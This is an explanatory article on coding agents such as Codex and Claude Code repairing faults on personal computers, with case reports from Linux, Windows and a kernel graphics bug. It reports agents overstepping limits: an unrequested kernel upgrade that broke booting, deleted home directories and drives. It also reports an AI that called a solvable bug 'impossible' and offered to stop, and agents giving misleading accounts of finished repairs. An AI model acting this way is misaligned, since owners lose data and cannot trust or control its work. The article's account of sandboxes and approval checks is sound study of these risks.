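# Coding agents that repair faults on personal computers, and what the reports show about AI autonomy

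## How a coding agent repairs a computer

A coding agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and reads the results in a loop until it judges the task finished. OpenAI built Codex and Anthropic built Claude Code for software development, but both can run in the terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer, so they can also work on the computer itself. Since 2025, owners have used them to try to repair faults in their own machines, from a laptop that would not sleep to a bug in a graphics driver. Some have published case reports, each an account of one repair attempt, usually written by the machine's owner. To judge what a case report shows about AI autonomy, readers need some knowledge of how agents work and where computers break.

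### The agent loop

Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The program on the user's computer assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of what the agent may change, the current folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, typically a command to run. If the model requests a command, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of commands, until the model returns a message instead and control passes back to the user.

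The model only produces text. The software around it, which Raschka calls the harness in *Components of A Coding Agent*, supplies the context and executes the commands. In a repair, the model writes a few commands that reveal the state of the machine, proposes a cause, writes a command to test it, and keeps or drops the idea based on the output.

A log from the consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Autonomous coding agents* (2025), shows how untidy this is in practice. Codex had to correct some badly formatted labels in a web application. It spent its first 17 log entries on the project's instruction files, then searched the code for "human readable" and similar phrases. Three times it ran into the same folder of irrelevant library files. A search for "capitalize" finally led it to an existing function that it could extend.

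A long repair can fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When that happens, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a session may get lost at this point. An instruction not to touch the disk partitions is therefore safer in the file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session than in the first message alone.

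The agent's closing message is weak evidence of a repair. In Bolin's account, it marks the end of a turn. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and the user receives "something it believes works". If the message reads "Wi-Fi now works after sleep", someone still has to put the laptop to sleep, wake it and test the Wi-Fi.

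Claude Code can run any command that its user could run. In manual mode, it asks before each file edit and each command. In auto mode, which current versions use by default for interactive sessions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. Repairs to an operating system usually also need administrator rights, which the owner of a Linux machine grants with the `sudo` command. The owner can stop the agent at any time and redirect it. An intervention is anything a person does during an attempt that changes its course, such as a reboot, a hint or an order to continue.

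### The layers where a fault can lie

A computer works in layers, and a fault in any of them can cause the same symptom. The examples here use Linux, whose source code is open to both agents and people.

| Layer | What it is | What an agent can read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settings | Configuration files and switches | The files themselves |
| System services | Background programs, such as the one that manages network connections | Service status, service logs |
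| Driver | The code through which the operating system operates one kind of device | Driver name, log lines, often source code |
| Kernel | The core of the operating system, which controls memory, processes and devices | Kernel log, source code |
| Firmware | Software stored on a device or motherboard, such as the BIOS, which runs before or beneath the operating system | Version numbers, some tables that the BIOS passes to the kernel, seldom source code |
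| Hardware | The physical parts | Device lists, sensor values, error messages from the layers above |

Most of this reading takes a handful of commands. `dmesg` prints the kernel's message log. `journalctl` searches the system's journal and can filter it by service. It can also retrieve kernel messages from before a restart, as Raspberry Pi Geek's *Evaluate systemd logs using Journalctl* explains. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reporting issues* uses faulty laptop Wi-Fi as an example of how to find a device's driver. The command `lspci -k` lists the devices on the computer's main internal bus and the driver for each, but it does not help with a Wi-Fi chip connected by USB. According to the documentation, no method of finding the driver is both universal and easy.

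An agent can read less about the lower layers of a computer than the upper ones. It knows the hardware only through what the upper layers record, and those records can mislead. According to the kernel documentation, bad memory causes many problems that look like kernel faults, and a BIOS update or a changed BIOS setting can look much like a fault in a new kernel. When an agent finds a kernel error in the log, the problem may therefore have started in a layer below the kernel.

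### Five stages of one repair

*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in Google's book on running large systems, describes troubleshooting as repeatedly forming hypotheses and testing them. On a personal computer, the work has five stages: reproducing the fault, observing it, finding its cause, repairing it and checking that the repair worked.

One example is a laptop that loses Wi-Fi after sleep. The laptop is invented, but the technical details come from a real fault. When the owner closes the lid and opens it an hour later, Wi-Fi doesn't work until the next restart.

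To reproduce the fault, the agent restarts the laptop and runs `rtcwake`, which puts it to sleep and wakes it ten seconds later. The Wi-Fi is missing after it wakes. The agent repeats the test because a single failure proves little. The kernel documentation mentions a bit flipped by cosmic radiation as a possible cause of such a failure. Repetition is especially important for sleep faults because some appear only on the second attempt (Wysocki, 2007, *Debugging hibernation and suspend*).

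The agent observes the fault by comparing the machine before and after sleep. Before sleep, the network service lists the card as connected and `lspci -k` names its driver. After sleep, the service lists the card as unavailable and the kernel log contains a timeout from the driver. The agent also reads the card's identification data, and every byte comes back as `ff`, the highest possible value, as it would if the card had no power.

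To locate the cause, the agent restarts the network service and then reloads the driver. Neither helps, which makes a fault in the upper layers less likely. If the log had offered no lead, the agent could have used a slower method from Wysocki's guide. Linux can test sleep at five increasingly invasive levels. The mildest only freezes the running programs, the next also suspends the devices, and later ones bring in the firmware and the processors. The tester starts with the mildest, repeats each level a few times and notes where the failures begin. If they begin with the devices, a driver is probably at fault, so the tester unloads half of the drivers and tries again, then keeps halving the remaining candidates. With 100 drivers and one faulty one, this takes about seven rounds, because 2⁷ is 128. Each failed round may require a reboot.

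On the invented laptop, the `ff` bytes suggest a problem with the card's power supply. *PCI Power Management*, in the Linux kernel documentation, defines two ways a device like this can sleep. In D3hot, software has put the device into a low-power state, while in D3cold the device has lost its supply voltage. The agent changes a setting to forbid D3cold for the Wi-Fi card and repeats the sleep test, and this time the network comes back.

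### Where workaround and root cause part

The owner could stop here and make the setting permanent with one short configuration file, though the laptop would use a little more battery power during sleep. That would be a workaround, which is a change that hides or avoids the symptom but leaves the root cause in place. The root cause is the defect whose correction removes the fault. On this laptop, it is in the BIOS routine for switching the card back on, which runs to the end, but the card still doesn't work. Only the manufacturer can realistically correct that routine, so for a root-cause repair the owner would have to report the defect and wait for a new BIOS.

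Zeller explains the reason for the distinction in *Fixing the Defect*, a set of lecture slides. A defect in the code creates an error in the program's state, the error spreads, and the user eventually sees a failure. A correction breaks this chain at the defect. As an example of what to avoid, Zeller describes a banking program that computes a wrong balance for account 123. A programmer adds a line that pays 45.67 into the account, which corrects the balance but leaves the faulty calculation in place. Zeller accepts workarounds where a correction is impossible or too risky, provided that the programmer marks them as temporary.

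A successful test cannot distinguish the two kinds of repair, since the symptom vanishes in both. If the Wi-Fi survives sleep without D3cold, the test shows that D3cold contributes to the fault, but not which component is defective. Two reports on the real laptop model behind this example arrived at the same setting but reached different diagnoses. *Intel BE200 Wi-Fi Resume Fix on Ubuntu 25.10* (gornostal, 2025), a repair guide that Codex wrote, names the card's driver and firmware as the root cause. Krasnova (2026), in *Disable D3cold on Intel BE200 Wi-Fi on Lenovo IdeaPad Pro 5 14IAH10*, traced the fault further and found that the connection above the card never came back, so the card and its firmware were probably not involved. (Krasnova had Claude's help with the patch, so the two reports do not compare an AI with an unaided human expert.) On another laptop with a similar symptom, Høiland-Jørgensen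 (2022) stopped the problem by disabling a different kernel option.

The last stage is verification, and one successful wake from sleep is not enough. The agent should run many sleep cycles, including a long one, reboot and test again, and check that no new errors have appeared and that the battery does not drain overnight. It also has to remove its earlier experiments. Before testing the patch, Krasnova removed a local workaround from the same machine, because with both in place a working card would not have shown whether the patch worked. Google's chapter recommends careful notes on every change, because without them nobody can return the system to its state before the tests.

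### Why a personal computer is harder than a code repository

Developers first built coding agents to work on repositories, the folders in which programmers keep a project's code and its history. Mistakes in a repository are easy to undo because an agent can work on a copy, run the project's automatic tests and discard the copy if the result is bad. In the Thoughtworks run, Codex worked in an environment that existed only for that task, but it could not get the tests to run there, and its finished change broke two of them.

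A laptop owner has one physical machine and often no clean copy to restore. Google's chapter describes the same problem with live services, where reproducing a fault may be unacceptable, and recommends using a second copy of the system, but few people keep a second identical laptop. The undo function in Claude Code restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but Anthropic states that it does not track files changed by shell commands, and system repairs consist largely of shell commands. The kernel documentation recommends making a fresh backup and having rescue tools at hand before starting, which is at least as important when an agent runs the commands.

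The agent also depends on the machine it is repairing. Codex sends a request over the network for every step of its loop unless the owner has set up a model on the laptop, so the agent stops working if a fault disables the Wi-Fi. The owner of the invented laptop would need a cable or a phone connection before the diagnosis could get past the first test. A reboot also ends the agent's process. Claude Code saves the conversation on disk and can resume it, but a person has to log in, start the program and tell it to continue unless somebody has automated the restart. Some of Wysocki's sleep tests can hang the computer, and then somebody has to hold down the power button.

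Many faults on a personal computer, such as a flickering screen, a crackling speaker or a whining fan, never appear in a log. The driver may record that the display is working when the screen is black, and the agent learns this only if the owner describes the problem or supplies a photograph. Some steps also have to be done by hand, such as reseating a memory module, plugging in a different monitor, or changing an option in a BIOS menu that is accessible only before the operating system starts.

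Closed firmware limits repairs in another way. In *Disable D3cold on Asus B1400 PCI-NVMe bridge*, Drake investigated a sleep fault on an Asus laptop and identified the exact hardware register write from which the machine could not recover, but the chipset's public datasheet does not list that register. Krasnova found a status value that differed between a working and a failed connection, but had to ask other developers what it meant. A more patient agent would not have done better in either case, because the information was not public.

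### Capability, reliability and autonomy

Reports of repairs tend to merge the claims that an agent can do the job, that it does the job reliably, and that it does the job alone, although the evidence for each is different.

One verified repair shows that an agent is capable of fixing that fault on that machine. A success rate is the share of attempts on a defined set of faults that end in a verified repair. Reliability is measured separately, by how consistent the results are across runs and conditions, how predictable the failures are and how limited the harm is. Suppose two agents each repair six faults out of ten. One repairs the same six every time and stops with a clear message on the other four. The other repairs a different six on each run and sometimes leaves the laptop unable to start. Their success rates are equal, but only the first is predictable enough for an owner to plan around.

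Autonomy is the degree to which an agent completes a task without intervention. It is independent of capability and reliability, since an agent can work entirely alone and still wreck the machine. If the owner of the invented laptop had connected a phone to restore the network, restarted the computer twice and told the agent to continue each time, the repair would still show capability, but only partial autonomy. The agent's reliability would be unknown.

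In the Thoughtworks article, the author gave agents the same prompt six times. The author reports that every attempt produced a working solution, but did not run all of the solutions. The agent found the existing function in only two attempts and wrote a duplicate in the other four. In the two attempts with Claude Code, the author had to approve every step.

In *Vibe-troubleshooting on Linux*, olekgor (2025) describes how a coding agent got a laptop's Wi-Fi working again after sleep, and calls such agents "absolute time savers". The diagnosis took five minutes and "several prompts", and the permanent change took two more minutes once the agent had administrator rights. The agent also fixed a problem with an external monitor. For a third fault, which the post does not identify, the agent's solution was worse than one the owner quickly found on the web.

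## Reports of everyday faults: repairs, failures and damage

In August 2025 Vinay Keerth, who blogs as stonecharioteer, described repairing a laptop with Claude Code. It was an Asus ROG X13 Flow, a convertible bought in 2022, with a recent installation of Linux Mint. Keerth wrote that it had never properly supported sleep. Keerth shut it down before every trip to a coffee shop, lost the open windows each time, and after 20 years of using Linux considered this normal.

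### Repairs that satisfied the owner

Keerth told Claude Code, "I'd like you to fix linux sleep on this laptop", then sat back and granted permissions while it worked. In the technical explanation, which Keerth also let it write, Claude attributed the fault to `systemd-logind`, the service that controls what a Linux machine does when the lid closes. According to Claude, the service could not distinguish a laptop on a desk with external monitors from one being put into a bag. Claude Code wrote a script that blocks sleep when an external monitor is connected. The whole change, including screen locking and a log of sleep events, took perhaps 50 lines of script and some service configuration.

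This explanation does not fit the complaint, because a script that sometimes blocks sleep cannot fix a laptop that was unable to sleep. Keerth later complains of the reverse, that the laptop went to sleep whenever the lid was closed at the desk, and remote connections dropped. Perhaps sleep had worked since the move from Fedora to Linux Mint and Keerth had never tried it. Keerth used to switch off an office MacBook out of habit too. Keerth gives no logs from before the change and does not say how many times the laptop slept and woke after it. The script was clearly useful, but the case is poor evidence that Claude Code diagnosed a sleep fault.

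The other faults Keerth reports are easier to judge, because in each case the change matches the cause that Claude Code found. The last column shows whether each change is a root-cause fix or a workaround, a distinction Keerth does not make.

| Symptom | What Claude Code found | Change | Kind of repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The battery ran out without warning | Linux knew the charge level, but no program was watching it | A script that checks every ten minutes and warns at 30% and 15% | Missing function added |
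| Volume and brightness keys did nothing | The key presses arrived, but had no commands attached | A command for each key, plus write access to the brightness control | Root cause |
| External monitors ran at 640×480 or not at all | The monitors' identification data was empty | USB-C instead of HDMI for one monitor, and display modes set by hand | Workaround |
| The picture stuttered | The laptop kept switching between its AMD and Nvidia graphics chips | Nvidia chip always on | Workaround |
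| A touch on the laptop's screen landed on another monitor | The touch area covered the whole desktop | Touch area restricted to the laptop's screen | Root cause |

The fourth repair increases power use because the Nvidia chip no longer enters a low-power state. For the monitor repair, somebody also had to try DisplayPort, HDMI and USB-C connections to find that the dock's HDMI output was the weak point. Some first attempts failed. Keerth kept a folder of screenshots so that Claude could see when a fix had not worked, pointed it to the right log lines when it missed them, and started background services by hand because Claude was not always good at starting them.

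olekgor's IdeaPad Pro 5, which lost Wi-Fi after sleep, is a simpler case. In early November 2025 it had just replaced a seven-year-old ThinkPad, and olekgor blamed the fault on the new hardware, which the Linux kernel and its drivers take time to support. The agent concluded that Intel's Wi-Fi driver and firmware mishandled entering the D3cold power state, and it created a system service as a permanent workaround.

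That is a workaround, and Krasnova's later findings suggest that the diagnosis was wrong about which component was at fault. olekgor didn't need to know this to see that the Wi-Fi had come back. However, olekgor reports no series of sleep tests and gives no cause for the second fault, in which the laptop didn't detect a monitor on its USB-C port before the repair.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models used in both accounts, so neither the successes nor the clumsier moments show how well current agents perform.

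### Two faults that nobody traced to their source

In *Codex Computer Use*, an undated post, the owner of another Lenovo laptop describes a fault that Codex investigated at length without finding the cause. The Windows laptop sometimes froze in use and sometimes would not turn on after sleep or hibernation. The power button, keyboard and lid then had no effect. The only reliable remedy was to remove the bottom cover, disconnect the internal battery, wait and reconnect it.

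Codex read the Windows event logs and built a timeline around each failure. After a freeze, the log contained a Kernel-Power 41 event, which often means only that the previous shutdown was not clean. There was no crash code, memory dump or hardware error. A normal Windows crash would usually have left at least one of these, so the machine had probably stopped at too low a level for Windows to record anything.

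Codex compared the logs of failed wake-ups with those of successful ones. The failures clustered around hibernation, in which the computer writes the contents of its memory to disk and switches off. Wake-ups from ordinary sleep, in which the memory stays powered, went normally. The Thunderbolt controller, which runs the laptop's fast external port, had produced a stream of errors, but it also produced them during successful wake-ups, which made it a less likely cause. Codex found the installed driver and firmware up to date. Lenovo's diagnostics reported an aged battery but no failing part, though an intermittent fault could have been absent while the tests ran.

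Only disconnecting the battery revived the laptop, which suggested a fault in the embedded controller or the main board's power circuits. The embedded controller is a small chip that handles functions such as the power button and the lid, and it keeps running when the rest of the computer is off. Neither Codex nor the owner could confirm the cause of the fault.

The owner switched from hibernation back to ordinary sleep. The failed wake-ups stopped for an observation period of unstated length, and the owner calls the result a workaround. It does not address the freezes during use, so Codex wrote scripts to record power events before and after the next incident. One script failed at first because it sent normal output and error messages to the same file, which Windows did not allow, and Codex corrected it.

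Codex lacked evidence here, and more reasoning would not have supplied it. Windows cannot log what happens while the machine is dead, the next failure might be days or months away, and each failure ends with someone opening the case. A repair shop could replace the main board and wait to see whether the fault returned. The owner could also have tested earlier versions of Lenovo's updates, since the failed wake-ups had become more frequent after recent ones. Going back to those versions carries its own risks, and the owner does not report trying it.

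Russell Coker's *AMD Video Drivers, LLMs, and Debian Kernels* describes a case from August 2026 in which Coker used a chatbot to investigate crashes. The workstation, which ran Debian Linux and had an older AMD graphics card, crashed every second day on kernel 7.1.6 and at least once a day on 7.1.7. Web searches for the error messages produced nothing useful, so Coker asked ChatGPT as a last resort. Coker ran the commands it proposed and reported the output. ChatGPT pointed to bugs in the driver but had no solution.

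After trying "every other convenient option", Coker installed a pre-release of kernel 7.2 that Debian classes as experimental. The workstation then ran for more than four days, which is a short test but some evidence that the fault is gone. If crashes came at random and averaged one a day, a machine that still had the fault would have about a 2% chance of running for four days without crashing (e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018). At the earlier rate of one crash every two days, the chance would be about 14%. A build server with an AMD card has also not crashed since the upgrade, and a test machine with an Intel card, which had repeatedly failed seconds after starting, now works.

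Coker concludes that the 7.1 kernels contain graphics bugs that 7.2 fixes. This is probably only part of the explanation for the AMD cards, because Coker's lockups began in early 2025, long before kernel 7.1. One of the published logs also contains a warning from AMD's display code under kernel 6.12.

ChatGPT could not install a kernel or watch the machine for a week, and the defect was in driver code that kernel developers seem to have already fixed. The most useful advice would have been to try the next kernel. An agent with administrator rights might have done that by itself, so the case is weak evidence against agents. Coker also warns that beginners could be tricked into running commands that expose sensitive data. An agent runs commands without anyone having to copy them.

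### Deleted home directories

A failed diagnosis usually leaves the computer unchanged, but some agents have caused damage. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, from October 2024, describes an early example. Buck Shlegeris's agent had logged in to a Linux desktop through an account with `sudo` rights. It began upgrading software, including the kernel, without being asked. When the machine did not switch to the new kernel, the agent edited the settings of the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The computer no longer booted. Shlegeris had watched much of this and let the agent continue because it amused him.

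The best documented damage is from July 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer was using Codex for a cleanup task on a Mac on 10 July, a day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Codex was running GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultra, a high-autonomy mode. A sub-agent, a second agent that Codex had started to review the work, ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. This command deletes a folder and everything in it, without a confirmation prompt and without moving the files to the trash. The folder was Shumer's home directory, which holds a user's documents and settings. Most of the files were gone by the time Shumer stopped the process.

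Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the mechanism in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. On macOS and Linux, the variable `$HOME` contains the location of the home directory, where many programs keep their settings. A developer who wants to try a program without disturbing the real settings can point `$HOME` at an empty temporary directory and delete that directory afterwards. GPT-5.6 attempted this but deleted the real home directory instead.

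Sottiaux did not publish the commands. Such an error can arise because a changed variable often applies only to the command session in which the agent changed it. The next command may start with the original value, so a cleanup line that would have been harmless in the earlier session now targets the owner's files.

Sottiaux said the deletions most commonly happened in Full Access mode, with the sandbox and auto-review both off. A sandbox limits which files and connections a command can reach, and auto-review has a separate agent check risky commands. Vaughan (2026) goes further in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, stating that none of the reported deletions happened behind the sandbox or with approvals on. OpenAI spoke of "a handful" of reports. It called the error extremely rare, and unacceptable even in unprotected mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full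 access*. Nobody outside the company can calculate a rate without the number of sessions in Full Access mode.

OpenAI had seen related behaviour before the release. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, documents that GPT-5.6 can look for another route and take a destructive action when it should ask the user. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* adds that OpenAI found the model slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected user data alone, although serious failures remained uncommon. System prompts that demand special persistence made the effect worse. This matters for repairs because an owner might naturally tell an agent to "keep going until the sound works". However, OpenAI's finding concerned standing instructions, and a single request may have less influence.

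In August, OpenAI changed Codex to check the target of a deletion command before running it, and closed a route by which users could enter Full Access mode unintentionally, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that the company also told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME` and added training against destructive actions. Neither account contains figures on deletions after the changes.

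Anthropic's Claude Code has made the same kind of error with `~`, another abbreviation for the home directory. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the command with which Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. The command listed three project folders and then, by mistake, `~/`. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recounts a report from 28 November 2025 in which Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~`. When it tried to remove the folder, it left out the quotation marks, and the system read the name as the home directory.

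Deletions have continued with newer models. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Another developer lost a 700 GB home directory while testing safeguards against such deletions. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a collision between variables. Anthropic's software had switched the session to the older Opus 4.8, which may have contributed.

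On Windows, links between folders can have a similar effect. A symbolic link is an entry in one folder that points to another, and a deletion script that follows the link also empties the second folder. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* reports that in September 2026 a cleanup script written by Claude Code failed to recognise some of these links and deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. It also damaged the project's local Git history, the record of earlier versions that a developer would normally use to restore lost files.

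Two Windows users lost far more data with Codex and GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a student describes asking Codex in March 2026 to delete unnecessary files from a project folder. Codex started deleting the contents of drive C. The student noticed only when Windows blocked the deletion of some files and error messages appeared. The student lost about 700 GB, and Windows needed repair. Another user in the thread had asked Codex to move some source code from drive C to drive D. Partway through, Codex reported that it could no longer find Git, which it had used earlier. After a restart, 240 GB of files were missing from drive D, and four recovery programs recovered almost nothing usable. Neither user identified the command responsible.

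These owners had asked for programming, backups or cleanup, and only the agent on Shlegeris's desktop was doing anything close to system maintenance. The deletions matter for repairs because an agent doing a careful repair also cleans up its experiments at the end. It is unknown how often agents make this error during repairs. Most of the evidence is owners' accounts and news stories based on them, although OpenAI's confirmation makes the July cases more certain.

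### Wear on solid-state drives

Codex also had a fault that did not depend on the model's decisions. *OpenAI Codex silently writes 640 TB a year to users' SSDs* explains that Codex logged its activity at the most detailed level in a small database on the user's computer. It deleted old entries as it added new ones, so the file stayed the same size and ordinary disk tools showed nothing unusual. Every entry still caused physical writes, and a solid-state drive can take only a limited amount of writing.

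Rui Fan, a user, measured 37 TB of writes while running Codex continuously for 21 days, or about 640 TB a year. Manufacturers typically rate a 1 TB consumer drive for 600 TB in total. At eight hours of use a day, such a drive would reach its rating in about three years. The first report of the bug dates from 10 April 2026, but OpenAI merged a fix only in late June, after the problem had attracted wide attention. Version 0.142.0 removed about 85% of the log writes. At that point nobody had publicly reported a drive failure caused by the bug, and many drives keep working well beyond their rating. Owners who left Codex running around the clock were most at risk.

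### The price of administrator rights

Most of the repairs in these reports required elevated rights. On Keerth's laptop, only the administrator could write to the brightness control until Claude Code changed the rule. On olekgor's, the agent needed `sudo` to install its service. The same rights let the agent on Shlegeris's desktop rewrite the bootloader settings.

Administrator rights can make faults in a coding agent's own software more damaging. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Code, a bug in its automatic updater altered normally restricted system folders if the user had installed the program with those rights. Some machines became unstable or crashed, according to Techzine's *Bug in Claude Code led to faltering hardware*.

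However, an agent does not need administrator rights to delete a home directory, because the files there belong to the user. Docker describes a case from late 2025 in which Claude Code started a deletion at the top of a Linux file system. Linux blocked the deletion of system folders such as `/boot` and `/etc`, logging thousands of "Permission denied" messages, but every file that the user owned was deleted. Withholding the `sudo` password therefore protects the operating system, which can be replaced, but not personal files such as photographs.

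Protecting the user's files requires a sandbox or a check on each command. Until April 2026, Codex users could choose between a default mode that often asked for approval and Full Access, which removed both the interruptions and the oversight. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a middle option, Auto-review, in which a separate agent approves or denies any action that would cross the sandbox boundary.

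Each of these is harder to use in a repair than in programming. A programmer's agent can do most of its work inside one folder, but an agent repairing the operating system has to work outside it. The user who lost 240 GB had switched on Full Access because Codex could not create files in the sandbox without resorting to Python scripts. Keerth sometimes let Claude Code run overnight without approvals and looked at the results in the morning. A user who has to approve dozens of commands, many of them unfamiliar, has a strong incentive to do the same.

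An approval step can also let a dangerous command through. In the Linux case above, the owner had left Claude Code's permission prompts on, but the prompts did not show how much would be deleted. (Docker sells software that isolates programs from one another, so it has an interest in this point.) A related difficulty is that a reviewing agent needs information about the specific computer, because the same edit to the bootloader settings may be the correct repair on one computer and stop another from starting.

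olekgor's repair suggests a partial way out. The agent made its diagnosis first and received `sudo` only when it had a specific change to make. Much of a diagnosis consists of reading, so an owner can keep the risky period short and ask for the exact commands before it begins. The backup that Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* recommends to anyone who grants generous permissions should be on a drive that is unplugged during the repair, since a connected drive is one more place that a mistaken deletion can reach.

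### What the repaired faults had in common

In the successful cases, the agent could fix the cause, or at least change a setting to avoid it, from the running system. Claude Code found that the brightness keys had no commands assigned and added them. The agent on the IdeaPad stopped the laptop from using one power state, and the owner could then put it to sleep and check the Wi-Fi. Testing either fix took minutes. On the Windows laptop, by contrast, the suspected chip left no log, and the next failure might have been months away. On Coker's workstation, the fault was in driver code, and a newer kernel from other developers stopped the crashes.

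Both changes are workarounds, although olekgor calls the one on the IdeaPad a permanent fix. The IdeaPad's Wi-Fi card no longer enters a power state from which it failed to return. The owner in *Codex Computer Use*, who does call the change a workaround, did much the same with the whole laptop by giving up hibernation.

The comparison rests on four posts by four owners, one of whom used a chatbot instead of an agent. The posts cover about a dozen faults, seven of them on Keerth's laptop. No owner reports giving the same fault to the same agent twice, and people whose attempts fail have less reason to write about them. Agents plausibly do best when they can get at the cause and the test is quick, but a few more detailed reports could change that conclusion.

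## Reports of repairs inside drivers and firmware

In August 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel and still leads its development, used an AI to track down a fault on one of his computers. The screen stayed black after a cold boot, which starts the machine from fully off. The cause was in the kernel's graphics driver, so testing an idea meant changing the driver, building a new kernel and restarting, whereas Keerth could test the brightness keys by pressing them.

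### Torvalds and the memory boundary

The computer had an Intel Battlemage G21 graphics card with 16 GiB of its own memory. The card compresses some of the data it works with and keeps its notes on the compression in a reserved area near the top of that memory, which Intel calls flat CCS. Programs have to stay out of it. Janulgue, an Intel developer, gives the rule in a patch for another Intel graphics driver: the usable memory is the total minus this area. (A news item quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Endures A Debug Session From Hell, 'Enormously Helped' By AI* (2026) expands CCS as "Compute Command Streamer", which is something else with the same initials.)

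When Linux starts, Intel's Xe driver reads from the card the address where the reserved area begins and treats all memory below it as free. The driver rounded this address up to the next multiple of 128 KiB before using it, so the memory it treated as free extended into the reserved area.

On Torvalds's card, the overlap was only 2,048 bytes. The reserved area began at address 0x3fafff800, in the base-16 notation that programmers use for memory, but the driver rounded this up to 0x3fb000000. The driver allocates memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, and a card with 16 GiB has about four million of them. The driver listed one whole page as free, although its upper half belonged to the compression hardware.

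On every cold boot, this page happened to receive part of a page table, the index that tells the graphics chip where a program's data is stored. This table belonged to the compositor, the program that combines all open windows into the picture on the screen. The compression hardware wrote its notes into its half of the page and overwrote the index entry for the memory that held the compositor's drawing commands. The compositor's first job failed because the chip could not fetch those commands. The display manager gdm, which runs the graphical login, restarted the compositor endlessly, and it failed each time.

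Restarting gdm by hand fixed the fault until the next cold boot, because the new index landed on a different page. *Torvalds*, a German article on the case (Cornelißen 2026), does not explain why gdm's automatic restarts of the compositor did not have the same effect. It notes that the fault is awkward to investigate because it disappears as soon as someone looks at it.

The compression hardware also left no trace in the driver's records. It writes to its area without a job from any program, and it starts before the first ordinary program runs. An investigator could see that the compositor had failed and, with some work, that its index was damaged, but could not tell from the driver's records what had damaged it. In Zeller's terms, the rounding was the defect, the missing index entry was the error in the program's state, and the black screen was the failure.

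The driver had a check for this kind of mistake. It calculated the start of the reserved area a second way, by subtracting the area's size from the start of the next reserved region, and compared the two results. The second result was always a multiple of 128 KiB. Rounding up made the first result a multiple of 128 KiB too, so the two matched and the check passed even when the true address was lower. The check is also part of a debugging option that normal kernels leave out.

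The rounding came from an earlier repair. In *drm/xe/vram*, Auld explains that the check had sometimes failed on Battlemage cards and that, under Intel's specification, software should round up to the nearest 128 KiB. *History log of /linux/drivers/gpu/drm/xe/xe_vram.c* dates the patch to 16 September 2024. Two colleagues reviewed it and a third tested it. Programmers use the term "plausible patch" for a change that stops the observed failure, whether or not it is the correct fix. Auld's patch stopped the failing check but introduced the fault that Torvalds encountered 23 months later. No AI seems to have been involved, so programmers can make this kind of mistake without agents.

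Torvalds and the AI needed 24 patches and 18 boots to find the cause. The patches made the driver report more and more about what it was doing, but did not repair the fault. The AI wrote this debugging code and analysed the output. Several times it wrongly answered that the problem was "impossible and unsolvable" and proposed writing a report about it instead, but it resumed the work each time Torvalds pushed. An owner who knew less about kernels would have had little reason to doubt that answer.

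Commenters on Slashdot said they had seen similar behaviour in Claude, which tends to suggest that more effort is not worthwhile after many rounds on one task. Torvalds suspects that people less stubborn than he is trained the AI. Neither observation shows how often an agent gives up on a fault it could have fixed. Cornelißen notes that Torvalds did not name the model.

The fix changed `round_up()` to `round_down()`, and Torvalds rounded to the page size instead of 128 KiB, so the driver gives up exactly one page. He also replaced the old check with one that can fail. The whole change is 18 lines long, according to Cornelißen. Slashdot reports that it went into the development version of Linux 7.3 and that Torvalds marked it for the stable kernels most people run.

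The page itself provided better evidence for this diagnosis than a working screen would have, since restarting gdm also produced a working screen. After the page was reserved, no program could write to it, but it still filled up with data in the pattern of compression notes, two bytes in every sixteen. Torvalds lists non-zero values at positions 369, 371, 373 and 375. If the positions count eight-byte entries, as the length of the values suggests, the page has 512 entries, and all four values are in the half reserved for the compression hardware, which begins at 256.

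The specification, which according to Auld calls for rounding up, may concern how the compression unit addresses its own storage rather than how much memory programs may use. This does not matter for the black screen, since rounding down only ever gives programs less memory.

Torvalds views AI favourably but not uncritically. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Turns to AI to Track Down Intel Xe GPU Bug* (2026), he complained about the hype around AI in October 2024, but by July 2026 he thought its usefulness was no longer seriously in doubt. He also let the AI write the technical explanation that accompanies the fix, and said so in the same place. Torvalds read and signed this explanation, which is the public account of the bug's cause.

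The evidence does not fully support Cornelißen's conclusion that agents are good for the repetitive work before an insight but not for the insight itself. Torvalds credits the AI with "much of the grunt-work" but does not say whether he or the AI first suspected the rounding.

### Brown and the number 4096

In August 2026 Doug Brown, who enjoys pushing old hardware past its official limits, asked Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Opus 5, why a computer hung. Brown could give it only the machine code of the BIOS, whereas Torvalds could read the driver's source code.

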